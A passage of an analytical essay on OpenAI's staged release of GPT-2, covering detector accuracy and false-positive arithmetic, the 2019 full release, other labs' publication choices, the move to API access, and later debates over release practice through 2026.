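Hao correctly reported that outsiders had begun "tackling the challenge" of detection, but she did not say how well their detectors worked. By November 2019, OpenAI had tried three detection methods.

The simplest detector counts words and pairs of adjacent words, giving more weight to those that appear in fewer texts. It learns from labelled examples which ones suggest a human or machine author. OpenAI tested it on an equal mix of human and GPT-2 text, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

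The second method uses the generator, GPT-2, to calculate how likely it would have been to write a given text. If the total probability passes a threshold, the detector labels the text machine-written. This method needs no extra training.

For the third method, OpenAI fine-tuned an existing language model, Facebook's RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's output from human writing.

| Method | Text tested | Accuracy |
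|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 124M model, any next word allowed | 88% |
| Word counts | 1.5B model, any next word allowed | 74% |
| Word counts | 124M model, 40 likeliest next words only | 97% |
| Word counts | 1.5B model, 40 likeliest next words only | 93% |
| GPT-2's own probabilities | 40 likeliest next words only | 83–85% |
| GPT-2's own probabilities | Output after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews | 76% |
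| Trained RoBERTa detector | 1.5B model | about 95% |

Text from larger models was harder to detect, but the method of choosing each word mattered as much as model size. When GPT-2 could choose only from the 40 most likely words, it never used the less expected ones that people sometimes choose, which made its text easier to detect. Someone misusing the model controls that setting and can also fine-tune the model. In a small first test, the Grover detector's accuracy fell steeply when the Middlebury team tried it on the team's extremist text.

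These results are relevant to Vanya Cohen's argument, quoted by Hao, that withholding GPT-2 kept back the best tool for detecting its text. There was good evidence for his argument in August 2019. Grover's developers had reported that their largest model detected text from the Grover family with 92% accuracy, and they argued for releasing large generators as a defence. *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover* (2023) also notes that Grover detected its own articles better than GPT-2 or two other language programs did.

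In OpenAI's November results, however, Solaiman and colleagues found that a RoBERTa detector was better at detecting GPT-2's text than a GPT-2 detector of the same size. A likely reason is that GPT-2 processes each word using only the words before it, while RoBERTa uses the words on both sides. Using both sides makes RoBERTa poor at writing but helps it judge a finished text. So the best detector did not have to be the generator, though it was still a large language model.

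The evidence better supports Cohen's broader point about access. OpenAI found that training on the larger models' output made detectors more accurate and robust. The samples from May were enough to build a detector for GPT-2 as OpenAI ran it, but researchers would need the full model's weights to test whether that detector still worked on versions an abuser had fine-tuned.

### Why 95% accuracy was not enough

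OpenAI wrote in August that a working detector would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, so 95% would probably be too low. The requirement is this high because most posts on a large platform come from people. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 10,000 (1%) are synthetic. If the detector is equally accurate on synthetic and human posts, the results are as follows.

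| Accuracy | Synthetic posts flagged | Human posts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

At 95%, about five of every six flags would accuse a real person. A platform could not delete posts on that basis.

In the Middlebury test, Grover missed most of the fine-tuned extremist text but labelled nearly all the human text correctly. The researchers argued that this could still be useful. If a detector almost never flags human writing but flags even 1 or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts, an investigator has good reason to suspect that the network is using a language model, although this method does not work for judging a single post.

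People can also help a little to detect generated text. Solaiman and colleagues cited a tool called GLTR, which shows readers how predictable each word in a text is. It raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. OpenAI put more hope in metadata, which is information about a post other than its words, such as how quickly someone wrote it, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. Solaiman and colleagues reasoned that if models eventually wrote exactly as people do, no detector could work from the words alone.

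OpenAI's investigators relied on this kind of evidence in 2026. For the June report, they linked accounts that had quoted the same post within a few hours, had all appeared in late 2025 and had few or no followers. Some of the fake accounts they linked to the network had apparently posted no ChatGPT text, so even a perfect text detector would have missed them.

### The full release in November 2019

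OpenAI published the weights of the 1.5B model on 5 November 2019. It said in the announcement that the model's articles were only marginally more credible than the 774M version's, and that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no actual misuse and no one writing code or instructions for it. OpenAI also wanted to complete its test case of staged release, even though larger models were already public.

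Some findings in the same announcement count against release. OpenAI reported that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and that its detector, which was 95% accurate, was not accurate enough to use alone. The propaganda finding, from Middlebury, was the kind of partner result that might have changed OpenAI's plans, but OpenAI went ahead with the release.

Releasing the full model was defensible, because by then withholding it would have achieved very little. Extremists could already fine-tune the 774M version or the Brown students' full-size copy. But this argument depends on what other people had published, and it would have justified release even if the Cornell and Middlebury results had been much worse. The absence of observed misuse adds little to the case for release, because there was much that OpenAI could not observe.

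OpenAI also said it was publishing the weights to help people detect GPT-2's output. Cohen had told Hao something similar in August. OpenAI released the RoBERTa detector at the same time, but conceded that abusers could use it to practise evading detection.

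## What became of staged release, and of Hao's view of it, after November 2019

Chip Huyen had told Hao that people would come to see staged release as an option, and Jack Clark hoped the GPT-2 record would help researchers handle more dangerous systems. Other labs held models back within months, though often for reasons that had little to do with fake news. OpenAI soon stopped releasing its language models in stages by size.

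### Who copied OpenAI, and why

The first lesson in OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* was that coordination between developers is "difficult, but possible". The developers who coordinated had mixed motives. Hugging Face announced in May 2019 that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that going first would have been unfair, and that it expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. AI21 Labs thought people were overemphasising the fake-news risk and doubted that anyone could suppress text generation, but it followed OpenAI's policy "for now" out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. Grover's developers staged their releases while arguing that large generators were useful for defence.

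Salesforce, by contrast, published the weights of CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, in September 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back a slightly smaller one. Richard Socher, who had said in February that nobody needs AI to create fake news, was a co-author of the CTRL paper. The paper discusses the ethics of releasing such a model, so Salesforce had taken up part of OpenAI's argument, though it did not release CTRL in stages.

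The largest companies were more cautious, and quieter about it. Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook all held something back because of risk:

- Facebook and Harvard researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for a June 2019 paper on detecting generated text, and did not publish it.
- Facebook kept back Pluribus, a program that plays poker better than people, because online players could have used it to cheat.
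- Google did not release a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot in January 2020, citing work still to do on safety and bias.
- Microsoft kept the weights of a 17-billion-parameter language model that it announced in early 2020.
- Microsoft also published a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations without the short piece of code that generates replies. Replacements were easy to find, and one of the chatbot's developers linked to them from the project's page.

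The Reddit case protected Microsoft from blame more than it protected anyone from the chatbot. Facebook's detection paper illustrates Vanya Cohen's complaint to Hao, because others working on detection could not use the model behind it.

Shevlane could not get interviews with the people behind these projects, so for the motives of Microsoft and Nvidia the thesis relies on "Cameron", the senior OpenAI figure, who had an interest in crediting OpenAI's example. Cameron said that Nvidia withheld the weights of its 8.3-billion-parameter model to avoid bad press, and that OpenAI had "changed the press dynamics" by talking about harm so loudly and for so long. Nvidia's behaviour is consistent with this, since it withheld only the weights and published the training code, which, unlike the weights, helps to sell its chips.

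Google had a similar conflict. Its free computing programme supplied both Connor Leahy and the Brown University team. Aaron Gokaslan told Shevlane that the programme's staff were happy to help but wanted the Brown model released quietly, to avoid a news story about Google handing out dangerous computing power. The Brown students used about $500,000 worth of computing to train ten versions, or about $50,000 per training run, and the first version turned out to be the best. Gokaslan thought that a patient person could have trained one for under $10,000, and that GPT-2 was therefore a poor candidate for staged release.

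Fear of embarrassment can still restrain a company, but it works best on organisations with something to lose. Shevlane notes that corporate labs review papers before publication and employ lawyers, policy staff and press officers, any of whom may object to a release. Universities have no comparable control over their researchers. Companies can also misuse that control. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked its researcher Timnit Gebru to delay publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not yet meet its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected that it wanted to suppress the discussion.

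Attempts to turn these separate decisions into a publication norm made slower progress. In March 2019, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner to discuss whether corporate labs should check papers for malicious uses before publishing. The guests did not agree, although one senior manager left intending to look into adding such a check. *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a split by profession. Many machine learning researchers, who would have had to change their habits, saw hype and a threat to replication. People working on AI policy mostly welcomed the effort, even if they did not think GPT-2 particularly risky.

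CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, noted that early leaders of machine learning had deliberately built those habits of openness so that others could evaluate their work and the whole field could advance. A new norm would have needed similar backing from senior researchers. From 2020 the NeurIPS conference asked authors to write about the wider effects of their work, and in 2021 the Partnership on AI published recommendations for responsible publication, but neither required anyone to withhold weights.

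### From published weights to API access

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in mid-2020. It has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish the weights and instead let customers use the model through an API on its servers.

Besides seeing prompts and refusing requests, OpenAI could now also limit how much text each customer generated, close an account, and correct a mistake for every customer at once by changing the model or adding a filter. None of this is possible once someone has downloaded published weights. Greg Brockman gave this reason when he said "There's no undo button for open source" in Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020).

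Staged release of weights is therefore less cautious than it sounds, because the developer cannot take back weights it has released. If OpenAI had discovered serious misuse of the 774M model in September 2019, it could have withheld the 1.5B model but not recalled the 774M copies people had already downloaded. API access also has limits, since a developer cannot recall text that customers have already generated, and thieves or competitors may release an equivalent model.

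OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the change, and said that selling access would help pay for its research. Because safety and revenue both favoured the API, the decision is weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities than its decision to withhold GPT-2, which brought in no sales. Cost also made GPT-3 harder to copy. Shevlane notes that training it took at least ten times as much computing as training GPT-2, which put it beyond the sort of sponsorship that students had used to copy the earlier model.

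The API let far more outside researchers test GPT-3 than the four partner groups that had studied the unreleased GPT-2. But they could only send it prompts, not examine its parameters, and only OpenAI could see how everyone else was using it. Shevlane concludes that, of the new arrangements the thesis covers, the API gave the lab the most ownership of its technology's effects on society and departed furthest from ordinary scientific publishing.

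Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report, later moved to Hugging Face and described the range of choices in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman placed releases on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable weights between them. The scale corrects the habit of calling a model simply "open" or "closed". Staging fits on it awkwardly, though, because a developer can stage a release in at least three ways:

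- **By size:** the developer publishes a small model first and larger ones later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
- **By audience:** the developer gives the same model to a few chosen people first and to more people later.
- **By form of access:** the developer lets people use the model on its servers before it publishes the weights, or never publishes them.

For GPT-3, OpenAI withheld the weights throughout and began with a waiting list, which it dropped in November 2021. Releasing a model to a limited group first lets the developer study the model it is considering for wider release, rather than a smaller one, but a small, cooperative group may not use it as the public will.

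### Hao's second look at OpenAI

In February 2020, three months after the full GPT-2 release, Hao published a long profile of OpenAI, *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*. She had spent three days at the lab's office and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees. A Slashdot post of the same title (2020) reproduces the opening, in which Hao reported a mismatch between what OpenAI said in public and how it worked in private. She wrote that competition and the need for money had eroded its founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration.

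In her August article for MIT Technology Review, Hao had left the judgments to other people, but in the profile she criticised OpenAI in her own voice. She wrote that it had "carefully crafted its image" and that employees' accounts suggested an obsession with secrecy, protecting that image and keeping staff loyal. She gave its steady supply of "headline-grabbing research" as one reason for its standing. She described OpenAI as having "catapulted" itself to prominence in both pieces, but examined how it had done so only in the profile.

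The difference in sources explains part of this, since for the profile she could compare the lab's public statements with what its employees told her. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) noted that she "stops short of dismissing its humanitarian mission", and described the profile as being about the difficulty of combining that mission with the need for revenue.

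According to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*, OpenAI said it had never meant journalists to think it knew GPT-2 was dangerous. It was not sure the model was safe, and it was more worried about text generators in general. The Next Web accepted the distinction but blamed both OpenAI and the reporters for the confusion, because OpenAI had covered the model and the ethics of releasing models in one email, and reporters then treated the two as one story.

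A lab that fears misuse and a lab that wants to protect its image will both publish less, so secrecy alone does not show which kind OpenAI was. A better test is whether it published things that made it look bad. With GPT-2 it did so at least sometimes, for example when it reported the Middlebury findings and the weakness of its own detector. Hao's profile is stronger evidence about OpenAI as a whole than about this release.

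Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) takes the criticism much further. Hao compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires, arguing that they take other people's data, labour and natural resources while claiming to act for everyone's benefit. OpenAI did not cooperate with the book. Hao is more concerned in the book with how much power a few companies have gathered than with whether a lab should publish its weights, which was the dispute in her August article. API access adds to that power even when it prevents misuse, because the company decides who may use the model and for what.

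### How the people responsible came to disagree

Clark left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, another AI developer. In a 2024 retrospective on GPT-2, Clark wrote that it is hard to predict when a risk will arrive. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's comparison with financial traders, who can be right about where a market is heading and still go bankrupt before it gets there.

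Clark had also become wary of policies that rest on a confident forecast of danger, such as licences for developing AI, because governments seldom give up powers once they have them. Clark's employer would be one of the companies that needed a licence. Clark still supported one recommendation from the February 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor AI's capabilities and its effects on society. GPT-2 had thus become the kind of historical example that Clark told Hao the field would need, though one of its lessons was about the drawbacks of being early.

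OpenAI went further in a March 2025 statement on safety, writing that it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise on existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them and improving the safeguards.

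Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and had since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported that he called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and said it foreshadowed that approach. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, without assuming a sudden jump.

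Brundage is right about the logic of staged release. Watching how people use a 355M model helps with a decision about a 774M model only if the larger one is a modest extension of the smaller. But OpenAI was right that rehearsal had been a motive. Clark told Hao so in August 2019, and Cameron called the decision symbolic. OpenAI's 2025 statement links that motive to the assumption that a dangerous system would arrive suddenly, but people can also rehearse for one they expect to arrive gradually.

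But "100% consistent" is too strong. OpenAI announced no stages in February 2019, and it could not withdraw a model after publishing it, whereas iterative deployment usually depends on being able to change or withdraw a model.

Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. To him, the 2025 statement seemed to treat concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which would be "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 differs less from this than Brundage implied. OpenAI first withheld the model without proof of harm, but by August 2019 it planned to publish the full version unless new evidence changed its mind.

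Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from earlier ones. Nolan noted that OpenAI's statement omitted "staged deployment", in which a small group tests a model before more people get it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that a gradual rollout can still expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them.

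### Release practice in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models on the same day, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. They have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. In 2019, OpenAI had relied on the Middlebury Institute to try malicious fine-tuning, when smaller versions of GPT-2 were already public. Testing first is better because nobody can undo the release, provided that the lab can make the model as dangerous as a determined attacker could.

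Anthropic stages releases by audience. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, describes two versions of one underlying model that do not differ in size. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

| Release | What the developer restricted | Can it withdraw access? |
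|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 weights, 2019 | Size, increasing over nine months | No |
| GPT-2 partnerships, 2019 | Audience | Yes, under the agreement |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Form of access, and audience until November 2021 | Yes |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Neither size nor audience | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | Form of access, with safeguards on some subjects | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 2026 | Form of access and audience | Yes |

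The release of Mythos most resembles the GPT-2 partnerships, but its purpose is different. OpenAI's partners got GPT-2 to study its dangers, while Mythos customers can use the restricted abilities in their own work. This gives defenders a tool before attackers have it, as Cohen had wanted in 2019, but only if they pass the developer's vetting.

The accusation of hype has returned as well. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Anthropic published claims about an unreleased model to build excitement before selling its shares to the public. François Chollet and others had said much the same of OpenAI in February 2019. Outsiders cannot easily check either the claims or the suspicion without access to the model, so a developer that wants people to believe its warnings has good reason to give independent testers early access.

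On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. OpenAI had named no such condition when it withheld GPT-2. But "improved" could mean many things, and Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has met the condition. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. OpenAI had announced no such restriction on its own staff in 2019. A few days before Amodei's post, Axios had reported that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI considered their companies' strongest internal models unsafe to release, and that Anthropic had responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In 2019 OpenAI had worried only about what other people would do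 with GPT-2.
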